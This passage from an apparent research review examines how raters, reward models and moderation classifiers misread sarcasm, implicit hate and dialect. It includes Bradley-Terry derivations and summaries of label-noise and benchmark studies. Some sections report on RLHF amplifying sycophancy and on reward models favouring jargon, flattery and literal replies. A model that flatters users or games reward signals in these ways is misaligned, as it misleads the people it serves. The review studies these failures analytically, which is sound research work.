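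### Which hints divide raters most?

*Latent Hatred* does not report how much agreement varied between its categories. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) does so for Persian. Three native speakers who had each lived in Iran for over twenty years labelled 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022. About 31% of the tweets were hateful, and 7% of those hateful tweets were implicit. Agreement between the raters (kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, but 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. It also depended on the type of hint.

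| Type of implicit hate | Share of implicit hate | Kappa | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 0.43 | 38% |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 0.55 | 27% |
| Other indirect language | 16% | 0.58 | 22% |

One tweet in the first row says that certain people had better not talk about religion any more "when they hug Chávez's mother". It refers to former Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who caused a religious controversy in Iran by embracing Hugo Chávez's mother at the Venezuelan leader's funeral. Without this background, the tweet hardly makes sense as an attack. An example of other indirect language says that a group of people "aren't Iranian", which is hostile on its face.

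Raters disagreed about references mainly because only some of them recognised the allusion. With sarcasm, they tended to disagree about whether a remark was hateful or merely critical. More background information could settle many of the disagreements about references. Those about sarcasm require clearer guidelines, or a decision about how harsh political mockery may be. The definition in *ParsHate* covers hostility towards political groups, and more than three quarters of the hateful tweets have political targets. One tweet labelled as hate mocks former president Hassan Rouhani for waving a key, his campaign symbol. Other guidelines might treat that tweet as ordinary satire.

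These comparisons rest on little data. The percentages imply only about 217 implicitly hateful tweets, about 35 of them in the last row. All three raters were women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees. The figures may also understate how difficult references are, because if most of the raters missed an allusion, the tweet was probably labeled "not hateful" and not counted as implicit hate. For the same reason, 7% is a doubtful estimate of how much Persian hate speech is implicit.

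### Insiders and outsiders

If raters need background knowledge, one solution is to ask members of the group that a post targets. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared these insiders with outsiders on posts about eight groups. Three insiders and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated how toxic each post would be to the group on a scale from 1 to 5, with scores above 3 counted as toxic. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

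Outsiders were more likely to see harm where insiders saw none than to miss harm that insiders saw. They overstated harm most clearly in posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people. They more often missed it in posts about Asian people, and the two errors were about equally common for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that greater sensitivity in the United States towards some groups may lead outsiders to overestimate harm. The question may also have contributed, since outsiders had to guess how other people would feel and may have chosen a high rating to be safe.

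Much of the 27.5% disagreement may be ordinary variation between raters. Agreement was modest, with alphas from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group. As a rough illustration, suppose that 40% of posts are toxic, as in this dataset, and that each rater independently judges a post correctly 80% of the time. Their kappa would be about 0.35. A majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time, so two panels of three would disagree on 2 × 0.896 × 0.104 ≈ 19% of posts even if both consisted of insiders. Unlike Lee and colleagues' study of five countries, *ModelCitizens* has no comparison with random panels. However, random variation does not explain the statistically significant differences between outsiders' and insiders' ratings, with outsiders' ratings higher for some groups and lower for others.

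Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether seeing a post within a conversation helps. GPT-4o wrote a comment before each post and a reply after it, in both a hostile and a harmless version. With this context, insiders and outsiders agreed more often about posts on Asian and Black people but less often about posts on the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. This may be because a conversation can contain further hints that only insiders notice. Context also tended to make posts about Muslims, women and Black people seem more toxic, and posts about the other groups less toxic. The overall share of posts judged toxic was 40% with and without context.

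A machine also wrote the original posts, so there are no authors' intentions to check the raters' judgments against. "Missed harm" therefore means only that outsiders did not see harm where insiders did. This is a reasonable standard for harm, since insiders are the people the posts would hurt, but it cannot show whether insiders better understand what a speaker meant.

Suvarna and colleagues recommend insiders' labels as the gold standard for detecting toxic language. They trained the same model on different sets of labels and measured how often it matched insiders' judgements on 669 test posts. It matched them on 75.2% of posts after training on insiders' labels and on 72.3% after training on outsiders'. Training on a majority vote of both groups gave 74.9%, about two posts fewer than insiders' labels alone, so adding outsiders' labels lowered agreement very little.

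Insiders also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group now use to express pride or solidarity. They asked 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities to judge 100 online texts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement (alpha) was only 0.15 among the LGBTQIA+ raters, 0.06 among the Black raters and 0.21 among the women. The raters received no training, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people interested in AI, so other groups of insiders might agree more.

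Knowing who wrote a text made little difference to how much raters agreed. Alpha for whether to report a text as hate speech was 0.18 when raters assumed that the author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed the author did not. In interviews, seven of the raters described how their personal histories had shaped their attitudes to these words. Two raters can both understand that an author is using a slur affectionately and still disagree about whether anyone should use it.

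## How does a literal reading pass from raters into a reward model?

A rater who misreads a user's message adds a wrong label to a reward model's training data, and the error can then affect how the model scores replies to messages no rater has seen. The harm depends mainly on how many other raters misread similar messages, and the number at which this becomes a problem can be estimated fairly exactly from the mathematics of reward models.

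### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give the usual version. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same message, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

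Only the gap between the two replies' scores matters. A gap of 0 means raters are equally likely to choose either reply, and a gap of 2 in A's favor means 88% of them choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible.

Consider one class of messages, such as "Wonderful, you deleted my file again" from users who want the file back. Reply A apologises and offers to restore the file, which suits the intended meaning. Reply B is "You're welcome!", which suits the literal one. Let q be the share of labels that follow the literal reading and so favour B, and let d = r(A) − r(B). The average loss per label, which training tries to minimise, is

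L(d) = −(1 − q) log σ(d) − q log σ(−d).

Its derivative is σ(d) − (1 − q), which is zero when σ(d) = 1 − q. Solving for d gives the fitted gap:

d = log((1 − q) / q).

If 30% of the labels follow the literal reading, the apology scores higher than "You're welcome!" by log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. At 50% the two replies score the same, and at 60% "You're welcome!" scores higher by about 0.41. For comparison, the raters in *iSarcasm* missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, although they knew they were looking for sarcasm.

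The derivation assumes that there are plenty of labels, that the reward model can fit them exactly, and that it treats all messages in the class alike. The least realistic assumption is that raters choose a reply based only on how they read the message. Some will pick the apology because it is polite, which lowers q even if nobody noticed the sarcasm. Others are swayed by how a reply begins. Lambert calls this habit prefix bias and lists it among those that pass easily to the final model.

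### What voting can fix

Developers can ask several raters to judge each pair of replies and keep the majority's choice. If three raters each take the literal reading with probability q, independently of one another, the majority takes it with probability 3q² − 2q³. This reduces an error rate of 0.3 to 0.22 but raises one of 0.6 to 0.65. The reward gap in favor of the intended reply goes from 0.85 to 1.29 in the first case and from −0.41 to −0.61 in the second. With 25 raters, the two error rates would be about 0.02 and 0.85. Voting amplifies whichever reading is more common, so it only helps if most raters understand the message.

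Majority voting helps much less when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the sarcastic messages are easy and mislead 5% of raters, while the other half are hard and mislead 55%. The average error rate is 30%, but a majority vote of three raters reduces it only to 29%, because the easy messages had few errors to remove and the error rate on the hard ones rises to 57%. In the extreme case, where 30% of the messages mislead every rater and the rest mislead nobody, voting changes nothing. If the reward model can distinguish the misleading messages from the rest, the result is worse than the average suggests. Every label for those messages favours the literal reply, so fitting can raise its reward above the intended reply's without limit.

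The *iSarcasm* raters agreed with each other far more than they would have if their mistakes were independent, so real sarcasm probably falls between these cases and full independence.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same formula to study another shared influence, the stress of reading disturbing material. They separate two problems. If a condition shifts raters' choices in one direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when the raters judge independently. Correlation between raters does not change the average shift, but it makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. In their example, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation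 among people who supply preference labels. The arithmetic applies equally to raters who share a country, a training session or a set of guidelines.

### Random and systematic errors

The harm that labelling errors do to one kind of message depends on where they fall, not just on the overall error rate. Suppose 20 of 100 messages are sarcastic and 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about four of them affect the sarcastic messages, and the reward gap there is log(16 / 4) ≈ 1.39 in favour of the apology. If all 20 errors fall on the sarcastic messages, every label for sarcasm favours the literal reply. Random errors shrink a gap but cannot reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels.

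Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public dataset of human preferences after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the two replies' reward scores for the smaller model, while the larger model required 33%. For pairs on which raters are almost evenly split, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 25%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

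Wu then swapped 30% of the labels in two more selective ways. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. If raters find sarcastic messages hard to judge, their mistakes will tend to fall on small-gap pairs, though the experiment did not look at what those pairs contained. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly notes that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that label noise in some public preference datasets is close to 50%.

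Corrections designed for random errors can fail on systematic ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) swapped labels to make shorter replies look better. Once the swaps reached 20%, a training method built to withstand noisy labels did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation.

Misreadings that raters share are also hard to detect with the usual test, which measures how often a reward model agrees with labels kept out of training. If the same raters supplied those labels, a reward model that takes sarcasm literally will be marked correct for doing so.

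### From scores to replies

When the language model trains on these scores, the penalty for drifting from its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the drift, multiplied by a coefficient λ that sets how strict the penalty is. For fixed scores, the ideal result has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ),

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives reply y to message x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. If the apology and "You're welcome!" are the only two replies, the odds of the apology are multiplied by exp(d / λ). Substituting the fitted gap gives

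new odds = old odds × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the exponent is 10. Suppose the original model apologised 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If 60% of the labels follow the literal reading, the new odds are 9 × (0.4 / 0.6)^10 ≈ 0.16, so the model apologises about 14% of the time.

| Share of labels that follow the literal reading | Reward gap | Right reply before training | Right reply after training |
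|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 55% | −0.20 | 90% | 55% |
| 60% | −0.41 | 90% | 14% |

The sign of the gap therefore matters more than its size. Labels from raters who misread sarcasm 45% of the time still improve the model, but if they misread it 55% of the time, training undoes much of what the model could already do. With a smaller coefficient, even a slight negative gap is decisive. At λ = 0.02, the result in the table's 55% row would fall below 0.1%. A larger coefficient limits the damage, and at λ = 1 the model in the last row would still apologise 86% of the time. A better starting point also helps. In the 55% row, a model that began by apologising 99% of the time would end at 63% instead of 14%.

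Direct preference optimisation gives the same result without a separate reward model, because it fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to the change in the model's own odds. The result is idealised in both cases, since real training usually stops before reaching it and a real model chooses among countless replies.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a model's tendency to endorse users' false beliefs, but its theorems hold for any trait a reply can have. Under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if replies that have it score higher on average than replies that lack it. Under strong optimisation, the average can be misleading because a few replies with extremely high scores may outweigh many ordinary ones. For example, a handful of charming literal replies could in principle outweigh many plain apologies.

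The researchers also tested whether the sign of the average score difference between agreeing and correcting answers predicts behaviour. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

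### When the raters make no mistakes

Raters who understand every message can still teach a model to read literally. Suppose the raters wrote the messages themselves, so they know exactly what they meant. Of the messages worded as praise, 90% are sincere and 10% are ironic. The raters always choose correctly, preferring "You're welcome!" for the sincere messages and the apology for the ironic ones. But the reward model's input doesn't include whatever distinguishes the two, perhaps because the clue is in an earlier conversation. The model therefore has to give the same scores in both cases. Since 90% of the labels favour the literal reply, the apology's score minus the literal reply's score is log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.2.

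This reward model is like someone who reads "Lovely weather" in a room without a window. The literal reading is its best guess, and it is correct for nine users in ten. This guess causes harm when the language model has information that the reward model lacks, or is better at using the information they share. With λ = 0.1, a reward gap of −2.2 divides the odds of an apology by about 3.5 billion. A language model that had recognised nearly every sarcastic complaint would stop apologising for them, although it might still explain the sarcasm correctly if asked.

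*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information hidden context, and proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. This can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a third reply says, "I've deleted it. Should I bring it back?" Sincere users rank "You're welcome!" first, this reply second and the apology last, while sarcastic users rank them in reverse. Although neither group ranks the third reply last, its Borda count is only 50%, compared with 90% for "You're welcome!" and 10% for the apology.

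The labels also don't record how much harm each mistake does. Suppose thanking a sarcastic user for their praise does 20 times as much harm as apologising to a sincere one. Always apologising would then do less than half as much harm overall as always thanking, but the reward model would still favour thanking.

### Easy irony and hard irony

So far the reward model has treated all the messages in a class alike. Real reward models generalise from some messages to others, which can correct raters' mistakes or make them worse.

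Suppose 80% of the sarcastic messages in the training data are easy to recognize because their wording is exaggerated, and raters misread 10% of those. The other 20% are deadpan, and raters misread 70% of those. What the reward model learns about the deadpan messages depends on which messages it groups them with.

| How the reward model treats deadpan sarcasm | Reward gap for deadpan messages |
|---|---|
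| Groups it with easy sarcasm | 1.27 |
| Treats it as a separate class | −0.85 |
| Groups it with sincere thanks, which outnumber it 19 to 1 | −4.18 |

In the first row, the reward model learns to recognize sarcasm from the cases raters understood and applies what it learned to the cases they missed, so it interprets sarcasm more accurately than they do. In the second, it distinguishes the two kinds of sarcasm well enough to reproduce the raters' mistakes exactly. A more discerning reward model can therefore do worse than a less discerning one. The last row combines raters' mistakes with hidden context and may be the most realistic for deadpan remarks, since they look so much like sincere ones.

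No study has measured which of these happens with irony, but there is some evidence about how reward models generalise. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of two preference datasets and compared how well it predicted a rater's choice between two replies when that pair was in its training data and when it was not. The model mostly memorised easy pairs, where the rater strongly preferred one reply. On unfamiliar pairs, it relied too much on simple cues such as the length of a reply and whether it complied with the request. Results were similar for a larger model from the same family.

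The first row of the table therefore looks optimistic. A reward model that memorises the easy cases and relies on simple cues elsewhere may learn that "Yay" before bad news calls for sympathy without learning anything that helps with a deadpan remark. However, the reward models in the study's main experiments had only about a billion parameters, and larger models might generalise differently.

### Do reward models pick up raters' habits?

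The formulas predict that a slight but consistent habit among raters will reappear in the reward model. The best evidence comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied five features of replies: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote replies to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. To add jargon, for instance, it turned "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The study then compared four reward models' scores with the majority choices of three people on 100 pairs of replies for each feature.

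The reward models gave the higher score to the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and to the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, the reward models and three language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs. But people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so the models' preference for lists was hardly an error.

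All four reward models learned from the same collection of preference data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the habits in a sample of 2,500 pairs. When only one reply in a pair had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference for jargon corresponds to a difference in reward of only log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18. But if two replies are otherwise equal, a reward model that has learned this difference will score the one with jargon higher every time, not 54.4% of the time. This may partly explain why the habits looked stronger in the models than in people. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with those of the new human judges.

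The raters behind the training data may have preferred replies with technical terms because those replies were more accurate, not because they liked jargon. In that case, the reward model learned to reward the terms rather than the accuracy. The same could happen with literal replies such as "You're welcome!", which is short, friendly and suitable for most messages that contain praise.

To repair the skew, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, added it to the rejected reply, and kept the original preference label. Extra training on these counterfactual pairs taught the reward models not to score replies higher for having the feature. The average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was largest for vagueness,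 at 22.8 points, and jargon, at 17.1. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the training overcorrected preferences that had not been too strong. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

This repair would be harder to apply to irony. Needless jargon makes almost any reply worse, but a literal reply is right whenever the user is sincere. A reward model trained to reject literal replies would start favouring apologies to people who are genuinely grateful. The training pairs would have to keep the message the same but change the context, and the label would have to switch when the context makes the message ironic. Somebody who understands both versions would have to label them.

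A reward model could pick up some literal reading from the pretrained language model it is built on, before any rater is involved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences between the underlying models persisted even when the preference data were the same. In *PILAPS* (2026), a test of implied meaning in English and Chinese, literal interpretations were the most common type of error in 31 of 32 sets of results from eight language models. They made up 79% of the errors on the English items written for the test. Labels from raters who take irony literally would reinforce this existing tendency.

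### What dialect shows about form and meaning

Dialect offers another way to separate what a message means from how it is worded. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 prompts and their replies from mainstream English into African American Language, a variety spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They used translation rules that African American speakers had helped to check. They then tested whether 17 reward models still gave the preferred reply the higher score.

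Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One reward model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal when a user asked, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that included a number. All 17 models also scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

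The translations may account for part of this. Speakers rated translations from one of the two methods only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward writing. On 2,365 texts with human translations, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media, which makes them an unusual test for a reward model, but the results weaken the case that reward models generally penalise the dialect.

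A follow-up, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), also found no uniform penalty. Elle gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream and African American English, each with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Algorithm prompts scored higher in mainstream English, while logic and planning prompts scored higher in African American English.

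These differences would matter less in training than they seem to. A language model learns from how the scores of replies to the same prompt differ, so adding a fixed amount to all of those scores doesn't affect what it learns. Mire and colleagues' results are more worrying because they compare different replies to one prompt. A model trained on such scores would drift towards answering everyone in mainstream English.

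Neither study traced the effect to particular raters. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain too little African American Language, which would be a gap in the data rather than a habit of the raters. The dialect results are therefore weaker evidence than the jargon results that reward models copy their raters. They do show that rewording a text can change a reward model's choice even when the meaning stays the same. To handle irony, a reward model would instead have to change its choice when only the meaning changes.

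### Has anyone tested reward models on irony?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a text reward model, given an ironic message, scores a reply that fits the intended meaning higher than one that fits the literal meaning. The formulas above therefore describe what should happen under their assumptions, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

The standard benchmarks do not fill the gap. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes four commonly used ones. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 test items covering several abilities, and PPE includes 16,038 pairs with human preferences. RMB focuses on helpfulness and harmlessness, while JudgeBench focuses on factual and logical correctness. Some of their messages may well be sarcastic, but none of the four benchmarks reports a separate score for irony.

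The closest thing to a direct test concerns speech. *WavReward* (2025) introduces a model that scores spoken conversations, and part of its 4,000-item test covers "implicit dialogue". But tone of voice can reveal what a speaker means, so success there would not carry over to written messages.

Researchers could test reward models for text with the preference pairs from *Understand the Implication* (2025), which used them to train language models. The paper made the pairs from datasets of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, with the correct interpretation as the preferred option and its opposite as the rejected one. For example, if Alan asks whether Barb is going to the party and she says that she has to work, "no" is preferred to "yes".

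A test of irony would also need to present each message in two contexts, one that makes it sincere and one that makes it ironic, with the same two replies in both. Otherwise a reward model that always rated apologies higher would get a perfect score on the ironic messages without detecting irony.

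## How well do safety classifiers and AI raters read implied meaning?

Researchers have tested safety classifiers on quoted abuse and veiled hate, and general language models as replacements for human raters, but they may not have tested reward models on irony. A model that recognises irony people miss could correct human raters' labels, while one that takes words more literally than people do would add errors to every batch it labels.

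### Counterspeech and the words it repeats

Gligorić and colleagues gave models hateful or false statements and the counterspeech people had written in reply. In one task, the model had to decide whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. In another, it had to decide whether the text was hate speech or, for the false statements, misinformation. The results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but they show how the failure works.

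GPT-4 mistook a mention of a statement for the writer's own claim in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did so in 7% of the replies to hate speech, but it mistook 20% of the hateful statements for mentions, compared with 4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate on average, but most of its mistakes were on replies that argued back.

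The results for detecting hate speech were as follows.

| Classifier | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

Perspective is a moderation tool from Jigsaw, which is owned by Google's parent company. ToxiGen is a collection of mostly machine-written statements, many of them hateful only by implication. The classifier trained on it did slightly worse than chance on this test. Perspective's insult score rarely flagged counterspeech, but it also missed most of the hate speech. The percentages imply that there were only 90 replies, so GPT-4's 9% is eight posts and could easily be several points too high or low.

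GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag a reply as harmful if it had also mistaken a mention for a use. With hate speech and misinformation pooled, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread this way, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that misreading a mention leads to the wrong flag, but this comparison can't establish that, because a confusing reply could cause both mistakes separately.

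Their experiment with prompts is better evidence. They explained the difference between use and mention to GPT-4, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave it worked examples, and asked it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech it flagged as hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The reported figures imply a drop from 23 replies to four in a larger sample of about 260. The examples alone reduced the share to 5.0%, and the explanation alone to 5.4%. With the full prompt, GPT-4 still caught 78% of hate speech, down from 80%, so the prompt did not merely make it flag less of everything.

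Some of the errors depended on individual words. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the counterspeech about Jewish people and 1% of the counterspeech about women. Replies to misinformation were wrongly flagged less often if they condemned it in strong terms such as "lies" or "fake" than if they corrected it politely. By this pattern, the words "disgusting lie" would make the earlier section's post about the uncle less likely to be flagged, and a calmer version would be at greater risk.

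Quotation marks did not help either, although they are the clearest sign of a mention. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. The gap was similar for replies to hate speech, but only seven of those had quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language because the quotation marks let them distance themselves from it.

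Human labels may partly explain why classifiers flag counterspeech. Gligorić and colleagues point out that researchers often ask raters whether a text contains rude or hateful language. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it does contain hateful language, so a rater who answers the question correctly will label the post as harmful. Earlier work found such labels in existing datasets, and a classifier trained on them will flag counterspeech even if it reproduces them perfectly.

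These errors can also distort research. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) used Perspective to score counterspeech in Reddit hate forums and found it 88% more toxic than the forums' other comments, excluding hate speech. The counterspeech may well be rude, but if Perspective scores quoted abuse as the commenter's own, part of the 88% difference comes from the quoted words.

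Hickey and colleagues used a language model to find the counterspeech, giving it each reply together with the comment it answered. Its labels were closer to the majority vote of three human raters than the labels from classifiers trained on earlier counterspeech datasets. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52.

### Veiled hate and friendly words

Commercial moderation tools make the opposite mistake with veiled hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five such tools between March and August 2024. Two of their four test sets came from ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of real posts that focuses on stereotypes. About half the texts in each of these two sets were harmless, and the hate in the rest was mostly implied.

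| Tool | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | Real posts: hate missed | Real posts: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 55% | 22% |

The 33% miss rate reported for OpenAI's tool is probably a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the tool classified 70% of the ToxiGen texts correctly. Since half the texts were hateful and the tool flagged 6% of the harmless ones, that accuracy implies it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. Google's tool missed relatively few hateful texts, but only because it flagged so many texts of both kinds.

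On a set of longer comments with explicit hate, the same five tools missed between 2% and 28% of them. The gap between explicit and implied hate is large, but part of it comes from the cut-off score above which a text counts as hateful. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen text, Perspective scores the hateful one higher 83% of the time. It detected some sign of hate in many texts that still scored below the cut-off. A website could catch more of these by lowering the cut-off, but it would also flag more harmless texts.

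To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in the misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Words for groups, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", pushed harmless texts towards a hateful label. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" pushed hateful texts towards a harmless one. A tool that scores text this way could easily label "You're so articulate for someone from that part of town" harmless, because it contains a compliment and names no group. One ToxiGen statement, which says that people's worth depends on how much melanin they have in their skin, is plainly racist but contains no slur and no name for a race.

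Two of the researchers also read 1,086 of the texts the tools had passed as harmless. Depending on the tool, they attributed 19% to 28% of the errors to implied hate and 4% to 9% to misleading positive words. In another 7% to 12% of cases they thought the text was not hateful, and in 12% to 18% they could not decide. Some of the apparent errors therefore reflect disagreement about the reference labels.

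### Sarcastic praise

General language models can do much better than these tools, but they vary widely. Haman produced 500 examples of hard sarcasm in three steps for ContentBench, his test of how models label posts about academic research.

1. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a post that praised a paper lavishly while describing weak evidence.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the post, and Haman discarded it if the model recognised the sarcasm.
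3. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the remaining posts, and he kept those that all three called sarcastic.

In a September 2025 test of 59 low-cost models, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the sarcasm in all 500 posts, GPT-4o-mini in 26% of them and GPT-5 Nano in 5%. Larger models did far better than smaller ones from the same family.

| Model family | Hard sarcasm recognised, from smallest to largest model |
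|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) | 1%, 53%, 97% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 53%, 93% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion) | 0%, 95% |
| GPT-5 (Nano and Mini) | 5%, 99% |

A model could get a perfect score on these posts by calling everything sarcastic, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not do this. It had an average F-score of 0.99 across five categories on another 500 ContentBench posts, divided equally between sarcasm, sincere praise, sincere criticism, questions and descriptions of procedure.

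On average, the 59 models recognised 52% of the sarcasm in the mixed posts and at least 93% of each other category. In one post, the writer praises a study for its "exceptional" robustness and mentions that the result holds as long as participant 12 stays in the sample. A finding that depends on one person is not robust, so the praise is sarcastic. Only 12 models recognised this, and all the others labelled the post as sincere praise. This is a clear case of literal-reading bias, because the models had five categories to choose from and all those that were wrong chose the one that matched the literal wording.

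Several features of the test limit how far these scores apply elsewhere. The posts are synthetic and include only clear cases, although this excluded few posts, since the three labelling models agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for the mixed set. Each post also contains the evidence against its literal reading, whereas Bojić and colleagues' raters had to judge "You've really outdone yourself this time" without knowing what the person had done. Finally, the instructions list and define sarcastic criticism as a category, which prompted the models to look for it.

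The choice of posts may also have favoured some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write and label them, which might have given an advantage to its smaller relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-5 also did both, and GPT-5 Nano still failed almost completely. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 100% even though it had no part in building the test. Selecting posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo misread probably hurt models with similar weaknesses. Haman also ran the GPT-5 models with minimal reasoning, so they might do better with more.

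A model's price was a poor guide to how well it recognised sarcasm. Labelling 50,000 posts would have cost about $1 with GPT-5 Nano, $2.31 with GPT-4o-mini and $1.18 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which recognised all the hard sarcasm. A developer who chose a cheap model without testing it on sarcasm could have got nearly perfect or nearly useless labels for about the same price.

### Satire in Romanian

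Newer and stronger models struggled on a different test. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) started with sentences from satirical and regular Romanian news sites. Human raters had labelled each sentence as satirical or not. The researchers replaced parts of each sentence with English, German, French or Italian to imitate how many Romanians abroad mix languages. People then checked 715 of the mixed sentences and kept the 391 that sounded natural enough.

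The scores below are F-scores averaged over satirical and regular sentences and multiplied by 100. Calling every sentence satirical would score 36.

| Model | No extra training | After training on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.1 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58.1 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.0 | not tested |

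Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download and train, started slightly ahead of the GPT-6 models, though its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna could be chance variation between runs. After training on thousands of human-labelled sentences and their mixed versions, it was more than 13 points ahead of every GPT-6 model.

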